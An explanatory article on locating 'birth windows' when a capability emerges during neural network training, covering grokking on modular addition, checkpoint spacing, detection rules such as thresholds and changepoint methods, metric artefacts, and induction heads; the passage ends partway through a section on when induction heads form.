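# Birth windows in training: locating the sharp emergence of a capability and telling it apart from delayed generalisation

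## What a birth window is, and what held-out tests add

A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, in many small steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that a language model's performance tends to improve smoothly when averaged over everything it is learning. The score on a single task, however, may sit near chance for most of training and then climb within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. A capability's birth window is the shortest interval between saved copies of the model in which the score makes most of its rise from its starting level.

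"Birth window" is a working term that no paper seems to define. Researchers instead use the terms "onset", "point of emergence", "breakthrough" or "phase transition".

### One run, two curves

A small example shows why dating such a rise takes some care. The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs, a small network trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The other 8,939 are the held-out examples, which are used only to test the network.

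Accuracy on the training pairs passed 99 per cent at step 136. Accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near chance (about one right answer in 113) for thousands more steps and passed 90 per cent only at step 10,017, which is 9,881 steps later. The two thresholds differ, but using the same one for both curves would widen the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead defines the delay as the ratio of the two times, which is about 74 here. In a companion run, modulo 53 and with half of all pairs in the training set, training and held-out accuracy passed the same thresholds at steps 93 and 1,637. Researchers use the term grokking for this pattern, in which held-out accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training examples.

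Neither of these moments is a good marker of when the model learned modular addition. At step 136 the network gets nearly all its training pairs right, but a lookup table with 3,830 entries could do the same without being able to answer a new pair. Step 10,017 is probably too late. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network trained on the same kind of task and found that held-out accuracy jumps after the network has already acquired a mechanism that generalises, while training is removing the memorised answers.

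An online explainer from PAIR, a research group at Google, gives an even simpler case. A network is trained to predict whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are noise, but they are enough to tell the 1,200 training strings apart, so the network can get every one right by memorising. Here too, training accuracy rises first, and accuracy on new strings stays close to random until it rises sharply. Nobody could tell from training accuracy alone whether the network had learned to ignore the noise.

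### The parts of a training run

A training step is one update of the weights. The network produces answers for a batch of examples, the loss measures how wrong they are as a single number, and an optimiser adjusts each weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Unlike accuracy, the usual loss depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer, so it can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100 per cent. 575-lab used all the training pairs at every step, so one step was the same as one epoch, a full pass through the training data. A language model in pre-training processes a small part of a very large text collection at each step, and may process much of that text only once.

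A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, which researchers can test later. 575-lab recorded accuracy at every step but saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, so researchers can date accuracy crossings exactly but changes inside the network only to within 100 steps. Checkpoints of large language models are often much further apart. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) uses ten published checkpoints per model. In one model, OLMo 1B, a sharp internal change fell between 117 billion and 264 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training text, and the paper acknowledges that the real transition could be sharper or smoother than it looks at that spacing. No birth window can be narrower than the gap between two neighbouring checkpoints. A window based only on the curves is also just a candidate until other seeds, other metrics or direct interventions on the network confirm it.

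The seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and, in some experiments, the order of its data. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much a capability's date depends on the task and how much on chance. Runs with the same seed can still differ. An earlier 575-lab run with identical settings, seed and choice of training pairs settled into a different internal solution and finished at 99.84 per cent held-out accuracy instead of 100. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor, which grew over 40,000 steps.

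Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, regardless of the training examples. With 575-lab's settings, each weight shrinks by about 0.1 per cent per step, so a weight that receives no gradient from the loss halves in roughly 700 steps. According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay removes the memorising parts of the network.

575-lab's network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, then updates these lists layer by layer using attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Each attention head computes, for every position, how much weight to give the other positions, and moves information from them according to those weights. MLPs transform the list at each position separately. 575-lab's transformer has one layer and four heads. Its three input tokens are the two numbers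 and an equals sign, and it produces the answer at the equals sign, so only the heads can bring the two numbers together there.

A circuit is a set of such components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a part of the graph of all the model's computations, where the nodes are components or internal representations and the edges are flows of information.

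### Four events that can come apart

When a network acquires an ability, at least four things can happen: an internal mechanism forms, a score computed from the model's outputs jumps, accuracy on held-out examples rises, and the ability becomes usable under ordinary prompts. These events can occur thousands of training steps apart, and their order varies.

To find out when a mechanism forms, researchers have to look inside the checkpoints. 575-lab tracked the lists of numbers that its network uses to represent each input. In the finished network, these inputs lie on four circles, which turns addition into rotation. One circle was clean by step 4,100, less than halfway to the rise in held-out accuracy, but the last was clean only by step 10,300, slightly after held-out accuracy had passed 90 per cent. So the mechanism has no single date either. A clean circle also does not prove that the rest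 of the network is using it. To get evidence of that, researchers have to interfere with the computation, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed selected parts and measured the effect on the loss. Their measures improved steadily well before the jump.

Something similar happens in language models that learn by filling in masked words. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that during a brief window of pre-training, these models' attention heads came to link grammatically related words, and the loss fell steeply at the same time. Grammatical abilities followed. The researchers also manipulated this attention structure during training, which tests whether the order was a coincidence, and concluded that the structure is necessary for the grammatical abilities to develop.

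A jump in a behavioural score is easier to date because dating it requires only the model's outputs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines the point of emergence as the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token is correct. In one task, the prompt repeats a string of numbers but stops just before the last one, which the model has to supply. This definition gives a specific date and is easy to apply to any public series of checkpoints. But it doesn't distinguish between trained and held-out examples, so if the prompt resembles something in the training text, the date could mark when the model learned a general rule or something much narrower.

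Held-out accuracy narrows that down but doesn't show whether people can elicit the ability. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) describes an image-generating model that learned to vary size and colour independently at a moment that shows up in neither its loss curve nor its accuracy curve. Ordinary prompts could elicit the ability only later. The authors hypothesise that this delay can be arbitrarily long, depending on factors such as how strongly the training data signal the concept. They distinguish their case from grokking because their tests lie outside the training distribution and the change they found inside the model was sudden, whereas work on grokking has mostly found a gradual build-up.

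The two findings can both be right. Barez and colleagues warn that internal and behavioural transitions need not coincide or be equally abrupt, and they use "phase transition" loosely for that reason. The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence of how the underlying mechanism is changing, since the mechanism may change gradually when the curve is sharp, or change while the curve is flat.

### Training time and model size

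"Emergence" is also commonly used for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. In a plot over model size, each point is a separate model, usually at the end of its own training, so a jump between two points doesn't show when in training the ability appeared. A birth window is located in training time, by following one model from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, measured emergence both during training and across model sizes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time. These units are called features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as applications of Newton's laws. In the 12-billion-parameter model, fewer than 3 per cent of the labelled features were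 active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 per cent were active at the final step, 143,000. The largest single rise, 55.9 percentage points, came between steps 30,000 and 40,000, just after a dip of 31.8 points. Across finished models of different sizes, the share of active features rose from under 5 per cent at 160 million parameters to about 95 per cent at 410 million. This is a sharp threshold in size, but comparing finished models does not show when during training the 410-million-parameter model crossed it.

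Some of the late births, and perhaps the dip too, may come from the measuring tool. Sawmya and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the final checkpoint and applied it to earlier ones. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature found at one checkpoint does not automatically have a counterpart at another, and that such tools work less well when researchers move them between checkpoints. A concept that the model first represented in some other way would therefore count as absent.

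Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoid this by training a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints and matching features by what they respond to. Of the long-lived features they examined, 37 of 51 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 29 of 49 in the 410-million-parameter model were already present by step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly. These early births don't necessarily conflict with the late births in *The Birth of Knowledge*, because the two studies count different things. Stecher and colleagues selected features that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, which excludes any feature born after step 40,000. Since they had no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, they cannot tell whether the early births were clustered together or spread across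 those steps.

Both studies date the birth of internal features, not of capabilities. The work on sparse attention patterns found that larger models acquire capabilities earlier on average, and that the same capability can appear at quite different points in training runs that differ only in their seed.

### What counts as held out

The meaning of a held-out score depends on how much the test examples differ from the training examples, and researchers use "held-out" for several degrees of difference.

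In modular addition, held-out examples are pairs of numbers the network has not seen in training, but some are reversals of pairs it has seen. For example, 40 + 75 and 75 + 40 have the same answer. If a random 30 per cent of ordered pairs go into training, about 30 per cent of the held-out pairs have their reversal in the training set. A network that had memorised its training set and learned only that order does not matter could therefore score around 30 per cent on the held-out set, far above chance, without having learned addition. Anyone who set the threshold for generalisation at 25 per cent would date it to when the network learned that order does not matter.

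In language-model pre-training, held-out examples may be unseen phrases. Researchers usually haven't set aside test sentences for a particular grammatical rule before training, so they sort them afterwards by whether the critical phrase has appeared in the training text. This split is rougher than one made in advance, because the training text may well contain a close paraphrase of an unseen phrase, and a phrase that is unseen at one checkpoint may have appeared by the next.

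Unseen combinations are a harder test. A model might train on large red, large blue and small red objects and then have to produce a small blue one. Only the combination is new, so success suggests that the model handles size and colour separately. New task formats keep the content the same but change how the question is posed, as when a model trained on sums in symbols gets one in words. Failure on a new format is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but fail to parse the request.

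One run can therefore have several generalisation lags, one for each kind of held-out test, and the model may never reach the threshold on the most distant test. The lag of 9,881 steps was measured on unseen pairs, so it is not comparable to a lag on unseen phrases, which is a different quantity.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a study of modular addition, looks for a window that contains most of the rise in held-out accuracy while the training loss is still roughly flat. It computes this window separately for each of two definitions of "held-out". A run passes only if it meets the criteria under both definitions and its final accuracy on all held-out pairs is at least 99 per cent.

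## How a candidate window is found in a series of checkpoints

To find a candidate window, a researcher chooses a score for one capability and computes it at every checkpoint. The researcher then estimates how much the score fluctuates before the rise, applies a rule to locate the rise, and reports it as an interval between two checkpoints. The last step is to repeat the procedure with other seeds and other scores. Each choice can move a capability's date, sometimes by thousands of training steps, and researchers choose differently, so two published dates are hard to compare unless the procedures match.

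### Choosing a score and measuring its noise

The score should cover one capability, because a score that mixes several will rise in stages. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small transformers on eight tasks at once, each with three levels of difficulty. The 1.8-million-parameter model learned to multiply two one-digit numbers by step 1,200, a one-digit and a two-digit number by step 5,400, and two two-digit numbers only by step 54,000. A single score for multiplication would therefore have no single birth window.

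The researcher also needs to know what score guessing would produce. A score of 50 per cent is chance level on a test with two possible answers but far above chance on one with 113. To put different tests on one scale, the researcher can convert each score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance level. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tested small language models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Chance is 50 per cent, so their main threshold of 80 per cent is 60 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score.

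A model may not start at chance. On pairs that contrast forms like "this sketch" and "this sketches", accuracy was only 17 per cent at step 200, so the model usually preferred the wrong form. Measuring the baseline at early checkpoints is therefore safer than calculating it from the number of possible answers.

Noise has two sources. One is the limited number of test examples. If a test has n independent examples and the model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Billa used 1,000 examples, which gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points at 50 per cent accuracy. Muckatira and colleagues had only 127 held-out pairs of the "this sketch" kind, which gives 3.5 points at 80 per cent accuracy. Much of this error stays the same from one checkpoint to the next, because an unusually easy set of examples is easy throughout training.

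The other source is the movement of the weights, which makes the score vary between checkpoints even on a fixed test. There is no formula for this variation, so researchers estimate it from a stretch of the curve before the rise. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) calculated the median absolute deviation of the step-to-step changes in their score over such a stretch (the median distance of the changes from their own median) and multiplied it by 1.4826. If the noise is normally distributed, this estimates its standard deviation (σ), and a single outlier barely affects the result.

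### Six rules applied to an invented run

The following numbers are invented. They are a model's accuracies on examples that it has trained on.

| Step | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Write s(t) for the score at step t, τ for a threshold, b for the baseline (the mean of the first three scores, about 0.02) and h for the final level, 0.83. Six common ways of dating the rise give these results:

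| Rule | Definition | Date in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| First passage | The first t with s(t) ≥ τ | 1,400–1,500 for τ = 0.5 |
| Sustained crossing | The first t with s ≥ τ at that checkpoint and the next two | 1,400–1,500, provided that the score at step 1,700 is also at least 0.5 |
| 10-to-90 per cent rise | From the first s(t) ≥ b + 0.1(h − b) to the first s(t) ≥ b + 0.9(h − b) | 1,300–1,500 |
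| Three-segment fit | The first bend in the three connected straight lines that minimise the sum of squared distances to the scores | About 1,290 |
| Changepoint | The split that minimises the sum of squared distances from the mean on each side | 1,300–1,400 |
| Largest step | The largest change between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by σ | 1,400–1,500 |

An entry such as 1,400–1,500 means the score was below the threshold at step 1,400 and had reached it by step 1,500. The score could have crossed the threshold at any step in between.

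First passage is the easiest rule to compute and explain, but a single checkpoint that scores high by chance can trigger it, and this is more likely in a longer series. The date also depends on the threshold τ, sometimes heavily. On the "this sketch" test, one of Muckatira and colleagues' models first reached 70 per cent on held-out pairs at step 500, 80 per cent at step 1,000 and 90 per cent at step 1,400.

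Requiring accuracy to stay above a threshold for several checkpoints reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky checkpoint for a new capability. Billa dates a task's acquisition to the first of three consecutive checkpoints with accuracy of at least 50 per cent. By this rule, the models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, between step 100 and step 56,000. The rule misses abilities that come and go quickly, and it can't confirm a rise at the very end of a run. It is also stricter later in training. Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps at first but only every 2,000 steps after step 50,000, so accuracy had to hold for 200 steps early in training and 4,000 steps late in training.

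Billa's threshold has a further problem on tasks with two answers. In the parity task, the model reads a string of bits and answers ODD or EVEN, so a model that always answers EVEN is right about half the time. At the last checkpoint before "acquisition" of the six-bit version, accuracy was between 42 and 49 per cent in the five models for which Billa lists it. Some of the acquisition dates may therefore mark only when the model learned to reply with one of the two permitted words. A threshold of 75 per cent, halfway between chance and a perfect score, would avoid this.

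The 10-to-90 per cent rise comes from electronics, where engineers use it to measure how quickly a signal switches. It fits the definition of a birth window most closely, because it gives an interval that holds most of the rise. But it depends on the final level, and scores often keep rising slowly after the jump. If the invented run later climbed from 0.83 to 1.00, the 90 per cent mark would move from 0.75 to 0.90. The window would then extend until the score reached 0.90, which could be thousands of steps later, even though the original jump had not changed.

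Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted three connected lines to each curve because their curves had a flat start, an abrupt rise and a plateau. They took the first bend as the emergence point. They note that earlier researchers had used the steepest slope or the first crossing of a threshold. A fit uses every checkpoint, so one noisy score matters less. However, three segments can be fitted to any curve, including a gentle one with no jump. The first bend also marks the start of the rise, whereas a 50 per cent threshold tends to mark the middle. The bend can fall between checkpoints, which makes it look more exact than it is. If checkpoints are 100 steps apart, a bend at "about 1,290" should be recorded as 1,200–1,300.

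Changepoint methods look for the place where a series stops behaving as it did before. The general version allows several breaks and chooses them to minimise the total error across segments, measured, for example, by squared distances from each segment's mean. Adding a break never increases the squared error, so without a penalty for each extra break, the method would put every checkpoint in its own segment. The number of breaks a researcher finds therefore depends on the penalty.

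Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied two changepoint detection methods to results from 67 grammar tests over the training of one language model. One method came from the software library ruptures. The other was a form of CUSUM (cumulative sum) that picks the split with the largest difference between the means before and after it.

These two criteria give different splits on the seven invented numbers. The difference in means is largest if the split falls between steps 1,400 and 1,500 (0.70, against 0.64 for a split one checkpoint earlier). The squared error is smallest if it falls between 1,300 and 1,400 (0.106, against 0.117 one checkpoint later). The results differ because the reduction in squared error equals the squared difference in means multiplied by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of checkpoints on each side. This factor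 is larger for more balanced splits. The difference in means lacks it, so a few unusual checkpoints at one end of the run can produce the largest difference.

The disagreement in Manna and colleagues' results is much wider. On nine tests, the model at first favoured the ungrammatical sentences and later the grammatical ones. CUSUM placed this change at step 20,367 on average, and ruptures placed it at step 6,994. The averages were much closer in the two larger groups of tests, at 7,351 (CUSUM) and 6,234 (ruptures) in one and 5,542 and 6,798 in the other. The missing factor may explain part of the gap, but the ruptures version also used a cost function that responds to changes in the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

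Both methods also detect change in either direction, so someone still has to check whether the score rose or fell. On 24 of the 67 tests, the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training, and the methods assigned dates to those tests too.

The largest-step rule works well when nearly all of the rise happens between two checkpoints. The invented run instead has two big steps, of 0.36 and 0.37. The difference between them is smaller than the noise, so choosing 1,400–1,500 over 1,300–1,400 is arbitrary. Uneven spacing makes the rule less reliable, because a slow, steady rise is larger across a gap of 2,000 training steps than across a gap of 100 and can look like a jump.

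### From two dates to a lag

The generalisation lag compares two first passages, one on trained examples and one on held-out examples, with the same threshold for both:

lag(τ) = t_heldout(τ) − t_train(τ)

Muckatira and colleagues define the lag this way, with τ at 80 per cent. Each date is an interval, so the lag is too. Suppose held-out accuracy in the invented run crosses 0.5 between steps 6,200 and 6,300, and accuracy on trained examples crosses it between steps 1,400 and 1,500. The lag is then at least 6,200 − 1,500 = 4,700 steps and at most 6,300 − 1,400 = 4,900.

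Suppose the same run had saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. We would know only that accuracy on trained examples crossed 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and that held-out accuracy crossed it between steps 6,000 and 7,000. The lag could then be anything from 4,000 to 6,000 steps. In general, with checkpoints d steps apart, a measured lag of L means a true lag between L − d and L + d.

The coarse version is enough to show a delay when the lag is nearly 5,000 steps, but short lags are less reliable. Muckatira and colleagues measured lags of 500, 200 and 100 steps on the "this sketch" test with three seeds. Their checkpoints were 100 steps apart, so the true value of the 100-step lag could be anywhere from 0 to 200 steps.

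To check whether such lags could be due to chance, they shuffled the examples into two random groups of the same sizes as the real ones 1,000 times and recomputed the lag each time. If c of the n shuffles give a lag at least as long as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(n + 1). The p-values were 0.001 and 0.003 for the two longer lags but 0.087 for the lag of 100 steps, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

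A lag can also be undefined. On sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat existing", held-out accuracy in one run reached 80 per cent at step 1,400 but never reached 85 per cent in the 2,000 steps of training. With a threshold of 85 per cent, the researcher knows only that the crossing would have come after step 2,000, and so can record only a lower bound on the lag. Dropping such cases would bias the average downwards, because it removes the longest delays. Muckatira and colleagues excluded tests on which held-out accuracy never reached 80 per cent, because they wanted to compare models before and after generalisation. Their lags therefore describe only delays that ended within 2,000 steps.

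### Where to put the checkpoints

Saving the weights at every step takes too much storage for most models, so researchers usually save more often where they expect change. Billa, Manna and colleagues, and Aoyama and colleagues all concentrated their checkpoints early in training. Aoyama and colleagues trained each model on a billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints, at first one million tokens apart, then ten million, then a hundred million. The uncertainty in dating a capability's emergence therefore grows from a million tokens if it emerges around 5 million tokens to a hundred million if it emerges around 500 million.

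This works for capabilities that appear early and badly for those that appear late. It also requires a checkpoint from before the capability appears. Aoyama and colleagues studied attention heads that, according to earlier work, form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. They judged Pythia to be the only public model family with early enough checkpoints. The first checkpoint of OLMo, another open family, comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the heads had probably already formed.

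Researchers who find a promising jump between two distant checkpoints can restart training from the earlier one and save more often. The new run locates the same event only if it retraces the original, which requires restoring the optimiser state and data order as well as the weights. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, restarted training from saved checkpoints of a one-layer transformer that was learning modular addition. Before taking any measurements, he ran the same continuation twice from each of three checkpoints and required the weights, optimiser state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. He points out that equal accuracy was not enough, because two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same accuracy.

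### Detector settings and control runs

Most detection rules have settings, which can determine whether the rule finds a jump at all. Xu (2026, *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 71 and built a detector that fires when the most recent weight updates quickly become concentrated in two directions. As a control, Xu trained the same networks without weight decay. These never generalised, so a good detector should not fire on them.

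With a window of the last 5 updates, the detector fired in all three networks that generalised and in all three controls. With a window of 10, it fired in all three controls but in only one of the networks that generalised. With a window of 20 or 30, it fired in every network that generalised and in no control.

Xu explains that the change he was trying to detect lasts about 25 epochs and that windows of 10 or less don't average out enough noise. In the networks that generalised, the detector also fired later with the widest window (epoch 180) than with the narrowest (epochs 144 to 153). If Xu had tested the narrowest window only on networks that generalise, it would have looked perfect. Researchers should therefore test a detection rule on control runs in which the capability never appears, and fix its settings before applying it to the runs being studied.

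The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of window. Li and Li trained a language model with 410 million parameters and, at every step, found the 983 neurons that contributed most to each of two closely related grammar tasks. Their score was the share of neurons that the two sets had in common. This measures the model's internals rather than a capability, but the arithmetic would be the same for accuracy. Between steps 79 and 80, the overlap rose by 0.154. That rise is 20.4σ if the noise is estimated from steps 1 to 17, before the first jump, and 6.2σ if it is estimated from the full run.

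The second jump stands out against either baseline, but the first is less secure. Between steps 18 and 19 the overlap rose by 0.067, which is 8.9σ by the early baseline but only about 2.7σ by the full-run baseline. Four steps later, during what Li and Li describe as a plateau, it changed by 0.074, more than in the first jump.

The score had evidently become noisier by step 80, so the first 17 steps are a poor guide to how unusual a change there was. The full run isn't ideal either, because it mixes quiet and noisy periods. It would be fairer to compare the second jump with the stretch just before it. The choice of baseline also matters in the invented run, where the largest step is about 12σ if the noise is estimated from the first four checkpoints and about 6σ if it is estimated from all seven.

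### Repeating over seeds

Billa trained every model size with three seeds and reports that the step at which a model acquired the harder tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. Some gaps were wider, as when the smallest model acquired three-digit addition at step 7,500 in the main experiment and at step 19,500 in the baseline run of a side experiment.

With variation this large, averaging the curves before looking for the jump can make a sharp event look gradual. If three runs jump from 0 to 1 at steps 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, their average climbs in thirds over 2,000 steps. Dating each run separately and then reporting the spread avoids this. In their analysis of what changed inside the models, Muckatira and colleagues computed the held-out crossing for each seed and then took the median.

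Repeating the analysis with other settings of the same rule also helps. Billa moved the accuracy threshold between 30 and 70 per cent and required 3, 5 or 10 consecutive checkpoints. The dates shifted, but on the harder tasks an internal change came before acquisition every time. The order of two events can therefore be less sensitive to the settings than either date.

### Are sharp jumps an artefact of the score?

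The most serious objection to birth windows is that the jump may come from how researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, but it applies equally to training time. In Billa's summary, accuracy can jump sharply where the log-probability of the right answer improves gradually.

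A score can rise sharply even when the model improves steadily. One of the two ways this can happen is when an answer has several tokens that must all be right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets an eight-token answer right with probability q⁸. As q climbs steadily from 0.6 to 0.8, the score rises only from 2 to 17 per cent. As q climbs from 0.8 to 0.95, a smaller change, the score rises from 17 to 66 per cent.

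The other involves single-token answers. Accuracy usually counts only the model's first choice, so the probability of the right token can grow from 0.001 to 0.3 without changing accuracy if a wrong token has probability 0.31. A small further increase then makes the answer correct.

Billa recorded both kinds of score for every task. The log-probability of the right answer reached the midpoint between its starting and final values 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50 per cent. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent. Since the model still can't do the task then, Billa concludes that the midpoint doesn't mark a real capability and uses accuracy to define acquisition.

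That is a reasonable choice, but the early date also results partly from the logarithmic scale. Halfway in log-probability means the geometric mean of the starting and final probabilities. Billa's models choose among 41 characters. If a model starts with equal probability on each and ends almost certain of the right one, the halfway point comes when the right character has a probability of √(1/41), or about 0.16. Log-probability rises a lot as the right character goes from very unlikely to somewhat unlikely, while accuracy stays the same, so the date assigned to learning depends on which score is used.

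The better test is whether a continuous score also rises sharply at the same checkpoints. Muckatira and colleagues computed the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and found that on most tests this margin generally increased over the same interval as accuracy. The jump in accuracy therefore reflected a real change in the probabilities the model assigned, but it looked sharper than that change. On the "this sketch" test, accuracy rose from 17 per cent at step 200 to 90 per cent at step 2,000. By step 500, accuracy had made nearly three quarters of its gain, while the margin had made just under half.

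An average margin can also be misleading. On the "there is" sentences, it was already positive at step 300, when accuracy was only 52 per cent, presumably because a minority of pairs with large margins raised the average.

Some jumps remain when the score is changed. Aoyama and colleagues tested whether a model could continue a repeating sequence of random tokens. They tracked accuracy, two measures of what individual attention heads were doing, and the average rank of the right token among all 50,257 possible tokens. In the model they plotted, all four changed abruptly at around the same time. Moving the right token from last place to second improves its rank but not accuracy, so a hard cut-off can't have produced this jump. The cut-off did affect when the jump appeared, since accuracy rose slightly later than the other three measures.

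Continuous scores also have the practical advantage that they can show differences when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Truong studied how a brief increase in weight decay would affect a network 500 steps later. At that point, accuracy was below 1 per cent for 61 per cent of his checkpoints and above 99 per cent for another 14 per cent, so it couldn't have shown a difference for most of them. He therefore used the logarithm of the held-out loss.

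The objection is a sound warning about any single curve, but it doesn't rule out birth windows in general. If accuracy jumps while continuous scores rise smoothly, the window still correctly dates when the model began to get the answers right, which may be all a user cares about, but it is poor evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model. If the continuous scores jump as well, the scoring can't fully explain the jump.

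### Jumps that the average loss hides

Scoring can also hide jumps. Suppose a capability affects one token in every thousand, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls by 3. The average loss falls by only 0.003, which is too small to notice. Many such drops at different times can add up to a curve that looks smooth.

Muckatira and colleagues found that training loss fell steadily while different grammatical abilities improved at different checkpoints. Between steps 400 and 500, accuracy on the "this sketch" test rose from 44 to 70 per cent. Average loss fell by only 0.15 over those steps, less than in any other 100-step interval they list from the first 600 steps, so anyone looking for the jump in the loss curve would have picked the wrong interval.

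A researcher who knows which capability to look for can test for it, but finding jumps that nobody thought to test for is harder. One approach is to record the loss on each example separately, group the examples whose loss drops at the same checkpoints, and read each group to see what its examples have in common. Another is to fit a hidden Markov model to several quantities recorded during training, such as the size and spread of the weights. In this model, the run passes through a small number of hidden states, each with its own typical values, and fitting it gives an estimate of when the run moves from one state to the next.

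Both approaches leave the researcher to work out afterwards what, if anything, the model learned at each transition. They also create more chances for error, since a rule that raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of curves will produce about ten false candidates in a search through a thousand.

General statistics of a run can also miss a large event. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested this with image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. He generated the training images from three known factors, so he could measure at each checkpoint how well a simple readout recovered those factors from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this "readability" rose and then fell abruptly. Events with known dates are rare, so these falls are useful for checking detectors, even though they are losses of something learned and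 not births.

Kakati then looked for the declines without using the factors. He tracked eleven signals, including the training loss, and applied three standard online alarms to each of them. An online alarm has to decide as the data arrive, whereas the changepoint rules above look back over a finished run. The online form of CUSUM, for instance, keeps a running total S of how far each new value x exceeds its expected value μ plus a small allowance k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

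S_new = max(0, S_old + x − μ − k)

It signals a change when S exceeds a set limit. The second method, an exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent values more weight. The third, Page–Hinkley, adds up departures from the running mean and compares the total with its most extreme value so far.

Even the best combinations of signal and method, which Kakati picked after seeing the results, flagged only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of onset, and they also gave false alarms in some runs that had no decline. During the declines, the loss mostly kept falling, and most of the other signals kept moving in the direction researchers usually take as progress. Kakati tried only three methods, on small encoders and one type of synthetic image, so a better detector may well exist. In these runs, though, only a direct test of what the encoder had learned reliably showed the decline.

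## Induction heads: a jump with little or no generalisation lag

In 575-lab's modular-addition run, accuracy on held-out pairs rose almost 10,000 steps after accuracy on training pairs. Language models show no comparable delay when they learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token A is followed by token B, and A later appears again, the model predicts B. Attention heads called induction heads produce this behaviour.

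### How an induction head works

Suppose a story introduces someone called Mira Voss, each name is a single token, and "Mira" has just appeared for the second time. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Voss":

1. At the first "Voss", a previous-token head in an earlier layer gives most of its weight to the position just before. It copies information about "Mira" into the list of numbers at "Voss", so that list now also records which token came before.
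2. At the second "Mira", an induction head in a later layer gives most of its weight to the position whose record matches the current token. That position is "Voss".
3. The induction head then copies the identity of "Voss" to the current position, which makes "Voss" a more likely next token.

None of these steps depends on what the tokens are, so the same two heads can continue any repeated pair. The previous-token head must come first, because the induction head uses the record it writes. According to earlier work that Aoyama and colleagues cite, a transformer needs at least two attention layers for this task unless its internal lists are exponentially longer.

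Researchers usually test for induction heads with a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. The prefix-matching score measures whether a head gives weight to the right place:

prefix-matching score = the average attention weight from position i to position i − (n − 1), over all positions i in the second copy

If n is 50, position 51 repeats position 1, so the head should attend to position 2, which holds the token that should come next. A head that always put all its attention weight on the correct position would score 1.

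The copying score, or logit attribution, measures how much the head's output directly raises the model's raw score for the right token, compared with the other tokens in the sequence. A head that attended to the right token but didn't pass on its identity could do well on prefix matching and badly on copying. Since neither prefix matching nor copying scores measure accuracy, Aoyama and colleagues also measured how often the model's first choice was right.

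### When the heads form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes the sudden formation of induction heads. During the same short stretch of training, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Aoyama and colleagues put this stretch at 1 to 3 billion training tokens. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, and the transition moved. This is better evidence that the heads are linked to the improvement than the shared timing alone.

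To find out what determines the timing, Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of batch size and context size (the number of tokens the model can use at once) and added six Pythia models. They took the first bend in a three-segment fit as the emergence point and arrived at this formula:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

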